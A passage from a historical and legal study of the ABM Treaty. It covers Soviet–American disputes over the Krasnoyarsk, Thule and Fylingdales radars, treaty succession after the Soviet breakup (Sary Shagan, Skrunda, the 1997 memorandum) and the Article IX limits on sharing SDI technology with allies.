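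The United States still had the stronger complaint. There had been no radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1972, so the Soviet Union could not claim to be modernising one. The Soviet radar also faced across the country's interior, unlike the one at Thule. The opinion writer in the Los Angeles Times who called the American radars violations as clear as Krasnoyarsk overstated the case. As military threats, though, the cases were fairly similar. In both, a government had put a warning radar in a forbidden or legally doubtful place, probably without intending it to guide interceptors.

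The governments disagreed about what the Krasnoyarsk radar in Siberia was for, but they agreed that the Thule radar in Greenland was for early warning and disagreed about what the treaty meant. Inspections could therefore help resolve the Krasnoyarsk dispute but would do little to resolve the one over Thule.

### What Moscow offered, and what it asked for

Both complaints went first to the Standing Consultative Commission, which settled neither. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, was unfair to say in 1985 that the commission had never resolved a significant compliance issue. In the 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union stopped operating an air-defence radar during ABM tests soon after the Americans complained to the commission. But Washington was by now reluctant to use the commission, and in 1988 it tried to skip the second of that year's two regular sessions.

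Moscow made its offers elsewhere, mostly in public or between ministers. *The ABM Treaty and National Security* gives the sequence:

| Date | What Moscow offered at Krasnoyarsk | What it asked in return |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | To stop construction | An end to the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales |
| October 1987 | To stop construction | Nothing |
| July 1988 | To remove the equipment but keep the buildings | American adherence to the traditional reading of the treaty |
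| September 1988 | To make the site an international space research centre | Nothing |
| May 1989 | To dismantle the radar completely, according to reports | American adherence to the traditional reading |
| September 1989 | To dismantle the radar completely | Nothing |

The "traditional reading" concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Reagan administration claimed that the treaty let it develop and test space-based defences if they used new physical principles. The Soviet Union and large majorities in both houses of Congress rejected this.

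Only the 1985 offer in this list required concessions on Thule and Fylingdales. Washington refused it, and London in effect did the same. According to Hansard (1986), Lord Trefgarne told the House of Lords that Britain had informed the Soviet authorities that Fylingdales and Krasnoyarsk were not comparable.

The exchange also became less attractive to the Americans. In 1985 the Thule and Krasnoyarsk radars were both under construction. Thule was working from June 1987, while Krasnoyarsk was still two empty buildings, so the United States would have given up much more than the Soviet Union in any later trade.

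In September 1987 Moscow let three members of Congress and their advisers spend four hours at Krasnoyarsk. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Give 3 U.S. Lawmakers a Tour of Controversial Radar Site* reported that the aim was apparently to undercut the Pentagon's claim that the radar could help complete a national missile defence. The visit went well for Moscow at first. The visitors announced that the site did not violate the treaty "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), presumably because it was far from finished. But they also brought home photographs, and Anthony Battista, a technical expert in the party, concluded that the site was an early-warning radar and that it was not very good.

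### The fallback positions of November 1987

That November, six Soviet officials signed *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, which noted that Moscow had repeatedly proposed mothballing all three radars and dropping the charges on both sides. The paper suggested two further positions.

The Soviet Union could promise to suspend all work at Krasnoyarsk for more than a year if the Americans did something similar in Britain and agreed to talks on their radars. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had announced an unconditional halt to construction in October, so the officials were seeking concessions for a step he had already taken. As a last resort, they would offer to dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries gave up their right to withdraw from the treaty for ten years.

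The last-resort offer included no demands about Thule or Fylingdales. It relied instead on a ten-year promise that would have made it much harder for the United States to deploy a defence based on SDI. The officials evidently valued this more than the removal of two warning radars. By September 1988 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, one of the six officials, was describing the offer to the Americans as an old proposal that still stood.

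### The failed review of August 1988

Washington instructed its delegation to the treaty review to reject any exchange of Krasnoyarsk for Thule and Fylingdales, and any offer merely to empty the Krasnoyarsk buildings, because the Soviet Union could have re-equipped them fairly quickly. The White House's *ABM Treaty Review* (1988) dates these instructions to 15 August. Washington wanted both buildings demolished and their foundations blown up. The delegates were to state their position on the other disputes without negotiating, and to keep the conference to a week.

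The administration's handling of the radar complaint was an internal compromise. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the Pentagon, the CIA and some of Reagan's advisers favoured declaring the Krasnoyarsk radar a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to end the treaty. The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, arguing that the United States had no plans for a project the treaty banned, while the Soviet Union could build a national defence relatively quickly if the treaty ended. Reagan put off the decision and ordered the delegation to press the issue at the review.

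The review opened in Geneva on 24 August. William Burns, head of the American delegation, had lunch that day with Viktor Karpov, who ran arms control at the Soviet Foreign Ministry. According to the White House messages in the *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States, Burns reported by telephone that the Soviets recognised the radar was "in the wrong location". Karpov suggested physical or electronic baffles that would limit the radar to tracking objects in space, with American inspectors to confirm it. When Burns showed no interest, Karpov said that Moscow might have to destroy the radar. In return he wanted a joint statement expressing satisfaction with the treaty.

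By 30 August he had retreated. He said he had no authority to promise demolition, and a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it. He suggested that Soviet and American crews might run the radar together to track objects in deep space. Washington refused because leaving the radar standing would not restore the warning time that the treaty was meant to give.

These messages do not record Karpov demanding anything at Thule in his private talks with Burns, though they are second-hand American summaries and may omit part of what he asked for. In the formal session, the Soviet delegation did express concern about another radar on allied soil, at Vardø in Norway. It said the radar, which had begun operating in 1987, had emissions close to those of ABM radars tested at Kwajalein. That comparison could have led to a charge under Article IX if the radar was American. The White House staff did not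 at first know what the radar was, and the State Department told the American delegation to keep it out of its reports because it was sensitive.

The review ended on 31 August without a joint statement. In its *United States Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the U.S. delegation said that the United States would have to consider declaring a material breach. The next day the Soviet Union publicly repeated that Krasnoyarsk was a space-tracking station, eight days after Karpov had admitted that it was in the wrong place. It also proposed that each side give advance notice of any large phased-array radar it planned to build, and asked to visit Thule.

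### "What you see is not as important as what we say"

Shevardnadze repeated the request when he met George Shultz, the American secretary of state, later in September. He said the Soviet side would drop the matter if a visit to Thule revealed no violation. Shultz declined with the words quoted above, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. He meant that the treaty allowed the United States to modernise an existing site, and that Soviet visitors would simply see that work under way.

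The exchange also damaged the Soviet case because Shevardnadze departed from his government's published argument. Three weeks earlier, the government had accepted that Thule was a warning radar and objected to its location. Shevardnadze agreed that modernisation was permitted, but said that using the site for an ABM radar was a violation. This brought him close to Article IX, though he did not cite it. Karpov quickly returned to the published argument, saying that none of the five old radars at the two sites had been a phased array and that the Americans could legally have built the new ones in Connecticut or Washington.

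The Americans were not entirely consistent either. At the same meeting they complained about Gomel, where the Soviet Union had moved parts of two ABM radars from a test range. Shevardnadze invited them to inspect the site again. Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, replied that the issue was the radar's location, not its purpose. Karpov had just made much the same point about Thule. Powell could answer that the treaty protected an old site in Greenland and none at Gomel, but that led back to the dispute over what "deploy" meant.

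The Gomel case shows how the two governments could settle a complaint when one of them cared little about the equipment. American officials inspected the radar parts in December 1987 but were still dissatisfied, so the Soviet Union destroyed them in the winter of 1988–89 while denying that it had broken the treaty.

### The Soviet admission and the offer of visits

In September 1989 Shevardnadze met James Baker, Shultz's successor, in Wyoming and agreed to dismantle Krasnoyarsk completely and unconditionally. Moscow also stopped making an agreement to cut long-range nuclear weapons conditional on limits to missile defences, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty* reported. In October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "to put it bluntly, a violation", in the same speech in which he condemned the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. The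 Los Angeles Times' *These Words Pack Meaning* described the admission as ending six years of denial.

After the Soviet Union gave up its Krasnoyarsk radar, it stopped calling for the removal of the American radars but still asked to see them. In February 1990 the United States agreed to let Soviet experts visit Thule and Fylingdales as a confidence-building measure, but did not concede that either radar was illegal.

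It is unclear whether the experts ever went. *The ABM Treaty and National Security*, the fullest account of the dispute from that time, records the American consent but no visit. If they did go in 1990, they would have found a finished phased array at Thule and a building site in Yorkshire. They could have counted antenna elements, measured the faces and perhaps satisfied themselves that there were no interceptors nearby, but a visit could not have settled whether Article VI allowed a new radar at an old site.

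### What Denmark and Britain could decide

Both radars stood on the territory of states outside the treaty. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Arctic Sentinels* says the US Air Force was at Thule with the permission of Denmark, which had sovereignty over Greenland. Britain and the United States signed agreements covering Fylingdales in 1960 and 1979, according to Subterranea Britannica's *Fylingdales Long Range Radar Station*. Either host could presumably have objected to a new radar, but neither had a seat in the commission where the Soviet Union made its complaint.

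American bases in Greenland had rarely been a prominent political issue in Denmark, and the radar became one only in early 1987, when it was within months of operating. Fischer describes a debate full of speculation and contradictory claims about what the radar could do. It ended when a broad majority in the Danish Parliament passed a resolution that the radar should not form part of SDI or any future ABM system.

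The resolution objected only to a possible later use of the warning radar, so it drew roughly the same line as Article IX. But it could not bind the United States, and Denmark would have had difficulty checking whether the Americans respected it, because they could have passed the radar's data to a missile defence elsewhere without changing anything visible at Thule. Fischer saw no breach of the treaty's spirit, but he thought the data might help a future American anti-satellite weapon, which was outside the resolution's stated concern.

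The British government's position was convenient but hard to defend. In November 1987 Lord Hatch asked whether Fylingdales met any of the five exceptions for large phased arrays. Lord Glenarthur replied for the government that Britain was not a party to the treaty and so had no standing to interpret it (Hansard, 1987). He added that the government was satisfied that the radar complied, because the United States had discussed the matter fully with Britain. Archie Hamilton, a defence minister, gave both answers again in 1989 (Hansard, 1989).

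Britain could not know that the radar complied with the treaty without interpreting the treaty itself or adopting the American interpretation. Glenarthur's answer suggests that it adopted the American one. Hansard (1989) records that Lord Kennet pressed the point in November 1989, after Lord Brabazon had called the Soviet objections a matter for the parties. Kennet asked whether Britain had less than full sovereignty over the base, or had agreed to the rebuilding without requiring that its own legal advisers consider it lawful. Brabazon said no, according to Hansard (1989), but he repeated that the two parties had to resolve their differences themselves and did not say what the British lawyers had advised.

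Ministers had a stronger case on inspection. After Shevardnadze asked in Wyoming for access to Fylingdales, Hamilton said that Britain had received no such request and that a visit would not resolve a legal dispute, according to Hansard's *Fylingdales Inspection Access*. He was right about the dispute, and his answer also shows that the Soviet Union had asked Washington for access to a British base, although Soviet experts could hardly have entered it without British consent.

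### A bargaining counter or a sincere objection

One reading is that Moscow never much minded the radars and complained about them to get out of trouble over Krasnoyarsk. It first raised them in the commission just after the Americans had raised Krasnoyarsk there, and its first public offer tied the two cases together. The November 1987 paper is the best evidence for this reading, because it was private and allowed for a settlement without any change at Thule or Fylingdales. Once Krasnoyarsk was gone, Moscow dropped its demand to remove the American radars.

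The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The Thule contract was only a few months old, so the autumn session was a natural time to complain about it, whatever the Americans were saying about Siberia. The Soviet Union also claimed to have been objecting to American phased arrays of the same type since 1975, eight years before anyone in Washington knew about Krasnoyarsk. That is its own account, but the confidential paper of 1987, which was not written for a foreign audience, also treats the American radars as forbidden. Several of the treaty's American negotiators agreed that they were.

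Linking the two issues does not prove bad faith either. The United States refused to conclude any new agreement on strategic arms while Krasnoyarsk stood, and nobody concluded from this that its objection was insincere. The 1985 offer would have stopped work on all the disputed radars, which a government that believed its own complaint might reasonably propose. Shevardnadze also asked for access to Fylingdales in 1989, at the meeting where he gave up Krasnoyarsk. The complaint was no longer useful for bargaining by then, which suggests it was sincere, although the request was easy to make and may have helped him defend the concession in Moscow.

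Soviet officials most likely believed the radars were illegal but not very dangerous, and so were willing to drop the complaint in exchange for something they wanted more. The bargaining seriously damaged the complaint because it paired a respectable legal argument with a radar that Moscow was describing falsely. Washington and London could respond to the proposed trade instead of the legal argument, and could truthfully say that the two cases were not alike. After 1989 the Soviet Union had nothing left to offer in exchange for the radars. Raytheon continued building at Fylingdales, and the new radar became operational on 1 October 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

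## National territory after the Soviet Union broke up

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, an ABM test range and several early-warning radars that it had built on its own territory were left in other countries. The only operational ABM system the Soviet Union had deployed, around Moscow, was still in Russia, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Understanding on Succession* (1997) pointed out. But if Russia took the Soviet Union's place in the treaty, some of the equipment the treaty regulated would now be abroad.

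| Installation | New host | Purpose | Was the host to become a party in 1997? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sary Shagan | Kazakhstan | Testing ABM interceptors | Yes |
| Balkhash | Kazakhstan | Early warning | Yes |
| Sevastopol and Mukachevo | Ukraine | Early warning | Yes |
| Baranovichi (unfinished) | Belarus | Early warning | Yes |
| Skrunda | Latvia | Early warning | No |
| Gabala | Azerbaijan | Early warning | No |

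Article IX was likely to apply only to Sary Shagan, because it was the only site on this list that clearly held ABM components. The others came under Article VI, which allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a party's territory.

The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* argued that if Russia had been the only successor, the test range and all the finished radars would have been inconsistent with the treaty, because they were outside Russia's periphery and Russia could not legally have transferred them. This seems too broad, because an early-warning radar was not an ABM component, so Russia could have given one away without breaching Article IX. The finished radars were also on the Soviet Union's periphery when it built them. The report's argument is stronger for Baranovichi, where Russia would have been completing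 a new radar on territory that was no longer its own. That would have broken Article VI even if the United States had agreed to exempt the older facilities.

### Deployment, transfer or neither

In the ordinary sense of the words, Russia neither deployed nor transferred anything at Sary Shagan in December 1991. The equipment was already there when Kazakhstan became independent.

Article IX could be read more strictly, as a continuing duty not to keep ABM components abroad. Russia would then have breached it as soon as Kazakhstan became independent. The text gives this reading some support, because Article VI(b) restricted only radars that a party deployed "in the future", and Article IX has no such words.

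Russia's best answer was that Sary Shagan was a test range. Article IX banned deployment abroad but did not mention testing, and the treaty dealt with test ranges separately, in Article IV. The United States was in a similar position at Kwajalein, which has belonged to a separate state, the Marshall Islands, since 1986. Russia also could not simply have moved its tests home, because Article IV confined them to existing ranges and any others the two sides agreed on.

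A transfer could still happen later, through ordinary dealings between Russia and Kazakhstan. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Sary Shagan*, Russia leased some of the facilities, and others went to Kazakhstan's National Center for Radioelectronics and Communications. The lease left Russia in control, so it raised only the question of deployment abroad. Giving facilities to the Kazakh centre looks more like a transfer, but it would have breached Article IX only if they included launchers, interceptors or ABM radars, not just things like workshops or power lines.

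### Who inherited the treaty

The treaty had no provision for one of its parties ceasing to exist. The United States generally presumed that its treaties with the Soviet Union continued with the former republics, which had promised to honour Soviet obligations. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Legislative Provision Regarding ABM Treaty* (1996) cites earlier cases, including the separation of Norway and Sweden in 1905. The presumption excluded Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania because the United States had never recognised them as part of the Soviet Union.

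This rule did not work well for a treaty that capped the total number of launchers. If each of the twelve remaining republics had inherited the Soviet Union's rights in full, each could have claimed its own site with 100 launchers. If Russia alone had inherited the treaty, the other eleven would have had no duties under it, and Sary Shagan would have been on foreign soil. In November 1997 President Bill Clinton wrote to Benjamin Gilman, a Republican committee chairman in the House of Representatives, that neither solution would have fully preserved the treaty the Senate had approved.

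Talks on a special arrangement began in the Standing Consultative Commission in late 1993. The United States proposed admitting any former Soviet republic that wanted to join. The Defense Department reportedly preferred a smaller group, because more parties might make the treaty harder to amend, but the White House sided with the State Department in leaving the choice to the republics. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took part. Armenia, Azerbaijan and Moldova said they were not interested, according to *Administration, Congress Continue Debate Over Membership, Future of ABM Treaty* (Cerniello, 1998).

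Russia wanted partners so that it could legally keep using the facilities. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine reportedly saw membership of arms control treaties as part of being independent states. Clinton added that Washington would probably not have reached a settlement with them on the strategic assets left on their soil if it had shut them out of such treaties.

### What the 1997 memorandum provided

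The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the Memorandum of Understanding on Succession in New York on 26 September 1997, together with agreements on theatre missile defence. The memorandum made these five states the parties to the treaty. The four former Soviet republics, called the "USSR Successor States", took on the Soviet Union's rights and obligations, according to the text in the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*.

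Article IV of the memorandum defined the Soviet Union's "national territory" as the "combined national territories" of the four successors, and its periphery as the outer edge of that area. Sary Shagan would therefore have been on national territory, whoever ran it. Baranovichi would have been near the western edge of the combined territory, so Russia could finish its radar there.

The new definition covered deployment but not transfer, because Russia and Kazakhstan were still separate states. Article VII therefore provided that Article IX and Agreed Statement G "shall not apply to transfers between or among the USSR Successor States". Russia could have given Ukraine an ABM radar, or the drawings for one, just as Soviet officials could once send them from Moscow to Kiev.

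The United States got no matching exemption for its allies, so it still could not have sent an interceptor to Britain, while Russia could have sent one to Belarus. The memorandum made this tolerable by limiting the four successors as a group to one deployment area and fifteen launchers at test ranges. "Capital" continued to mean Moscow. A launcher that Russia gave Belarus would have counted towards the group's total, but one that the United States sold to Britain would not have counted towards any total.

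The exemption also applied only within the group. Kazakhstan could receive ABM designs from Russia, but as a party it would have had its own duty under Article IX not to pass them to anyone else. Uzbekistan and Georgia had been Soviet territory in 1972 but were now foreign states for the purposes of the treaty. Before 1991 Moscow could have sent ABM components to Uzbekistan without breaching Article IX, but under the memorandum Russia could not.

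Under Article III of the memorandum, each successor had to apply the treaty on its own territory and to its own activities, wherever it carried them out. So both Russia and Kazakhstan would have been responsible for Russian tests at Sary Shagan. Denmark and Britain had no such responsibility for the American radars at Thule and Fylingdales.

### Latvia and the radar at Skrunda

The combined territory did not include Latvia or Azerbaijan, both of which had Russian-run radars. Article V of the memorandum allowed the successors to "continue to use" any facility "currently located" in a state outside the treaty, if that state consented and the use remained consistent with the treaty. The word "currently" ruled out new foreign sites. The article did not make clear whether Russia could replace the equipment at an existing site, the same question Washington and Moscow had argued over in the case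 of Thule.

A separate agreement had already answered this question for Latvia. Russia made the withdrawal of its troops conditional on keeping the radar at Skrunda, about 160 kilometres west of Riga, until it had a substitute, and Latvia refused to let the radar stay indefinitely. On 30 April 1994 the two governments agreed that Russia could operate it until 31 August 1998, for a rent of $5 million a year, and would then have until 29 February 2000 to dismantle it. Hübschen (2000), who represented the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) on the committee that oversaw the agreement, describes how it worked in *The Skrunda Agreement and the OSCE's Involvement*.

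In August 1995, OSCE inspectors recorded what was at the station, and they then returned about twice a year. They checked that the Russians kept to limits on personnel, weapons and ammunition and did not modernise the radar or change its technical parameters. They also checked that Latvia was supplying electricity, water and radio frequencies. The inspectors found no breaches while the radar was operating. Hübschen was judging his own mission, but the outcome supports his assessment.

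In early 1998, with the replacement radar at Baranovichi behind schedule, the commander of Russia's strategic missile forces called for an extension of the accord on the station in Latvia. Interfax's *Latvia Will Not Extend Accord on Russian Radar Station* (1998) reported that Latvia's foreign minister, Valdis Birkavs, saw no chance of one. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Moscow offered non-discriminatory trade terms in return, but Latvia still refused. Russia switched the radar off on the agreed date and finished dismantling the station in October 1999, four months early.

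Latvia set an end date for Skrunda and received inspections that neither superpower had accepted in 1972, so it had more say over the site than the ABM Treaty would have given it. Russia also gave Latvia a second, disused installation at Skrunda, which an American company was to demolish, according to LETA's *Dismantling of Skrunda Base Planned* (1994). If that installation had contained ABM components rather than a warning radar, handing it over would have been a transfer banned by Article IX.

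The American view that Latvia had never lawfully been part of the Soviet Union also had an odd implication for Skrunda. It meant that Skrunda had always been outside Soviet national territory, so Article VI did not allow any radar that the Soviet Union put there after 1972. Washington does not seem to have pressed this argument, and during the Cold War it evidently treated the line that Moscow actually controlled as the Soviet periphery.

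### The objections in Congress

Many members of Congress argued that the memorandum amended the treaty and therefore needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. It gave rights and duties to states that had not had them, and it redefined the territory that the treaty covered. The Clinton administration replied that the treaty's limits were unchanged. The successor states could still have only one site with 100 launchers, and could not defend their whole territory.

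The administration also argued that deciding who succeeds to a treaty is part of the president's power to recognise states and carry out treaties. The Justice Department added that when the Senate approved the treaty in 1972, diplomatic practice was for treaties to survive the division of a state.

The administration was right about the numerical limits but less convincing on territory. In April 1997 the White House wrote to Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, that the memorandum was meant "to reconstitute the original treaty arrangement as closely as possible" and did not need Senate consent. But in the same letter, printed in the Congressional Record, it accepted that Congress had to approve a change to the map used in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), because the Senate had approved that treaty on the basis of the original map. The ABM Treaty had no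 map, but the senators who approved it in 1972 presumably thought they knew what "national territory" meant, and giving the phrase a new meaning was at least as large a change as altering the CFE map.

Critics also feared that the four successors would vote together against American proposals to loosen the treaty. John Holum, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, testified that the three smaller states had taken part in the talks on theatre missile defence without complicating them. The fear was still reasonable, because more governments would have to agree to any future amendment.

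Other critics opposed any succession to the treaty. *Six Reasons Why Arms Control Advocates Are Wrong* (Rivkin and Casey, 2000), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the treaty had ended with the Soviet Union. Rivkin and Casey reasoned that no surviving state continued the Soviet Union's legal personality, and that no group of them could perform all its obligations under the treaty. They also asked why Washington had signed an agreement on succession if the former republics had become parties automatically.

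This argument proves less than they claimed, because governments often sign agreements to settle a legal doubt, as the two sides did with Statement G in 1972. The administration weakened its own case by being inconsistent about who the parties were. In May 1998 Clinton told Congress that Russia was "clearly" a party and that there was "a strong case" for the other three. In February 1999 his administration reported that it had avoided calling any of them parties, according to Spring (1999) in *The ABM Treaty with Russia*, another Heritage paper.

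In May 1997, the Senate approved the CFE changes on the condition that the administration submit the memorandum for a Senate vote. The administration lacked the votes to defeat the condition, so it agreed. Clinton said he would submit the memorandum after Russia ratified START II, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The Russian parliament approved START II in April 2000, but Clinton left office without sending the memorandum to the Senate.

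### Why the memorandum never took effect

The memorandum could enter into force only after all five governments ratified it. Ukraine's parliament approved it by 294 votes to 1 in January 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Ratifies ABM Succession MOU*. By November 2001, all four successor states had reportedly ratified it, although Russia had attached a condition that the United States had not met. The United States never ratified the memorandum, so it never entered into force.

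The exemption for transfers among the successor states and the new definition of national territory therefore never took effect. In a Justice Department memorandum, *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty*, Yoo and Delahunty (2001) concluded that if the treaty had survived at all, it appeared to bind only the United States and Russia. On that view, Kazakhstan was a foreign state, and the legal status of Sary Shagan was as uncertain as it had been in 1991. This hardly mattered in practice, because the United States had signed a document approving Russia's use of the range and would have found it awkward to object.

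The ban depended on national borders, but the negotiators of 1972 made no provision for those borders changing. They could have defined "national territory" as it stood at signature. That would have kept Sary Shagan within the permitted territory after 1991, but it would also have let Russia put launchers in any former republic that agreed to host them, without giving those republics any duties of their own. The memorandum avoided this by making the hosts parties to the treaty and giving all four successors a single shared limit. However, it needed the agreement of five governments at a time when many American senators no longer wanted the treaty.

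## Transfer, blueprints and allied research

A government can help an ally build a missile defence by giving it a finished component, part of a component, a design or general scientific knowledge. Article IX banned transferring finished components, and Agreed Statement G banned sharing some designs. Neither text mentioned parts of components or scientific knowledge. These omissions became important in 1985, when the United States began talks with its allies about joint research for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

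### What a government could hand over

The treaty did not define "transfer". The word plainly covered selling or giving away an interceptor, a launcher or an ABM radar, and presumably also lending one if the borrower's soldiers controlled it.

Parts are harder to classify. A radar contains transmitters, computers, cables and power supplies, most of which have other uses. A ban on every part would have stopped the United States from selling an ally any chip that it also used in an ABM radar, but exempting all parts would have let a government ship a whole radar in pieces and claim that it had sent only parts.

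The treaty covered a complete, unassembled component shipped in fifty crates, because its definition of components included those under construction. But it had no rule for shipping half the parts to an ally that could make the other half itself.

Article IX let the parties share general knowledge about missile defence. For example, an American physicist could lecture in Munich on how the atmosphere weakens a laser beam, and an American general could explain to NATO colleagues why missile defences needed phased-array radars.

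### "Specially worked out for the construction"

Statement G banned the transfer of a document only if it was prepared specially for an ABM system or component and would help to build one. Drawings for an ABM launcher met both conditions, and a textbook on radar met neither. A report on an interceptor's accuracy in a test met only the first, because it would not have helped a factory make the interceptor. Drawings for an ordinary computer met only the second, because they were not prepared specially for missile defence, even if an ally later put the computer in an ABM radar.

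Dual-use designs were more difficult cases. Suppose an American company designed a large mirror for an observatory, and SDI engineers found that it suited a laser weapon. The United States could have sent the original drawings to an ally. If the engineers then redesigned the mirror to withstand the laser's heat, Statement G would probably have covered the new drawings, although the ally might have learned almost as much from the originals.

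Under Statement G, whether a drawing could be shared therefore depended on the purpose it was made for rather than its usefulness for missile defence. This protected ordinary trade in technology, but it also gave governments a reason to design equipment for another purpose and share the design before adapting it.

### The allies join SDI

Reagan announced SDI in March 1983. The Pentagon's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) estimated the cost at about $26 billion over five years and said that many allies were interested in taking part, largely because the technologies might have other military and commercial uses.

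Britain signed a secret memorandum on participation in December 1985. West Germany and Israel signed agreements in 1986, and Italy followed on 19 September that year. According to the Heritage Foundation's *America's Allies Continue to Join the Strategic Defense Initiative*, American officials had by then expressed interest in more than two dozen projects that Italian companies had proposed. Japan joined in 1987, and Washington hoped to get advanced lasers, microchips and computers from it.

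Allied countries received only small sums for SDI research. *Growing Allied Role in SDI Research* (Loebs, 1988) reports that the United States had awarded them just over $125 million in contracts by April 1988. Congress had given the programme $1.4 billion for 1985 alone. Some of the allied work, such as Israel's Arrow interceptor, was also aimed at shorter-range missiles, and the treaty did not limit defences against those.

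### "Short of ABM component level"

In its 1985 *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative*, the Pentagon said that the treaty permitted joint programmes with allies on data and technology "short of ABM component level", so allies could work on parts. In a footnote, it added that the treaty neither limited nor defined "subcomponents".

Two years later, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization returned to the subject in its *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1987). It listed the agreements with Britain, West Germany, Israel and Italy and told Congress that the administration had adopted guidelines for all exchanges of data and research. Its description of the guidelines did little more than repeat Article IX and Statement G, so Congress learned little about how officials would judge a particular drawing.

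The Pentagon also relied on the distinction between components and adjuncts, devices that only assist an ABM system. One experiment, the Airborne Optical Adjunct, was an infrared sensor on a Boeing 767 that would find and track warheads to support a ground radar. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization argued that the device could not substitute for an ABM component because of the limitations of the aircraft and the sensor. On that reasoning, the United States could have given an ally a copy without breaching Article IX.

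Article V also distinguished research from development. It banned the development of mobile ABM systems but did not mention research. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began with field testing of "either a prototype or breadboard model", meaning a rough working assembly. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) quotes his testimony. The Pentagon's 1985 report cited Smith for the same rule but left out breadboard models, so its version could have allowed field tests of them, which Smith would have called development.

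This distinction was a good defence under Article V but a poor one under Article IX, which does not mention development. Statement G covered drawings, which engineers make before they test anything. The Pentagon treated conceptual design as research, so an American laboratory could lawfully have designed a space-based interceptor. If the laboratory had then sent Italy drawings detailed enough to build from, the United States would have breached Statement G, even though nobody had built or tested the interceptor. Keeping a project at the research stage reduced the risk of a breach only indirectly, because early research produces few drawings that detailed.

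### Were these only American readings?

The United States is open to the objection that it drew these lines itself and then declared that it had complied with them. The Pentagon partly conceded this in 1987, when it wrote that it sometimes had to "infer" standards because the treaty did not fully define its terms. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, the official in charge of buying weapons, consulted Pentagon lawyers and the staff of the Joint Chiefs before clearing doubtful projects, and the Soviet Union had no part in these decisions.

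The objection is weakest when applied to the line between research and development. American negotiators explained their view to the Soviet delegation in 1971, and the Soviets seem to have accepted it without a formal agreement. In 1972 the Soviet defence minister, Andrei Grechko, told the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet that the treaty placed "no limitations whatsoever" on research and experimental work. But Grechko was talking about a country's own research, not about sharing the results with allies.

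Only the treaty's text supported the claim that it did not limit parts. The negotiators wrote "components" in Article IX and could have added parts if they had wanted to. But the United States took a stricter view of the Soviet radar parts at Gomel. In the 1988 instructions printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, it treated the construction of a base for one radar as the start of an illegal deployment, and said it did not matter that the equipment was not operational. It wanted the Soviet Union to cut up or crush all the parts.

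American lawyers could answer that the Gomel parts belonged to radar types the Soviet Union had already tested in an ABM mode, while the SDI parts had never belonged to a working ABM component. The difference is real, but the Pentagon had promised Congress "a single standard for both sides", and it is hard to imagine Washington accepting a shipment of ABM radar parts to East Germany on the ground that the treaty did not limit subcomponents.

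The argument that a device was only an adjunct depended on the device's performance, which the other side could not easily measure. The argument could also become outdated, because a better sensor might have let the same aircraft replace a radar. An ally that already had the aircraft would then have needed only the upgrade.

The Reagan administration's broad interpretation of the treaty threatened Article IX more than any of these distinctions did. The Heritage Foundation had argued in April 1985 that Article II covered only the technologies of 1972, and that the ban on developing mobile systems therefore did not apply to devices such as lasers. The administration announced a similar reading that October. Article IX uses the same terms, "ABM systems" and "components", so if the broad reading was right, the ban on transfer did not cover many of the technologies that SDI was studying, and the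 United States could have given Britain a finished laser weapon and its blueprints.

Reagan kept to the restrictive reading as a matter of policy, and the British government relied on this. In May 1986 Lord Kennet asked whether Washington had promised not to use American-funded research in Britain for tests that broke the strict interpretation. Lord Trefgarne replied that the Americans had "made it clear" that they would follow a restrictive interpretation, but he did not say that Britain had received an undertaking (Hansard, 1986). In 1987 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization told Congress that the president had reserved the right to restructure the programme under the broader reading.

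Washington thought the Soviet Union might raise Article IX in connection with SDI at the 1988 treaty review. The reply it prepared, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, repeats almost word for word what Congress had heard about the guidelines. Washington also instructed its delegation to avoid discussing "the precise legal meanings" of the treaty's provisions, so the review was unlikely to produce an agreed definition of transfer.

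In another prepared answer, the delegation was to say that information passed to third countries would not contain "ABM designs or specifications". This went further than Statement G, which covered only documents for construction. A specification can describe what a device must do without explaining how to build it.

Some supporters of SDI thought the ban went too far. In the early 1990s the Heritage Foundation's *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles* objected that the United States could not transfer ABM "components and technologies" to Britain, Germany and Israel, although all three had taken part in SDI. It proposed that the two sides relax the ban for non-nuclear technology. The paper overstated the ban, since Article IX did not cover technology in general, but its objection suggests that the ban mattered in practice to those who wanted to share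 missile defences with allies.

### When the ally supplies the design

Article IX and Statement G restricted only what the two parties gave "to other States". Neither text applied if a British company invented a better sensor and sent the drawings to the Pentagon. Much SDI cooperation was meant to work this way, with allies supplying ideas and equipment that the United States lacked.

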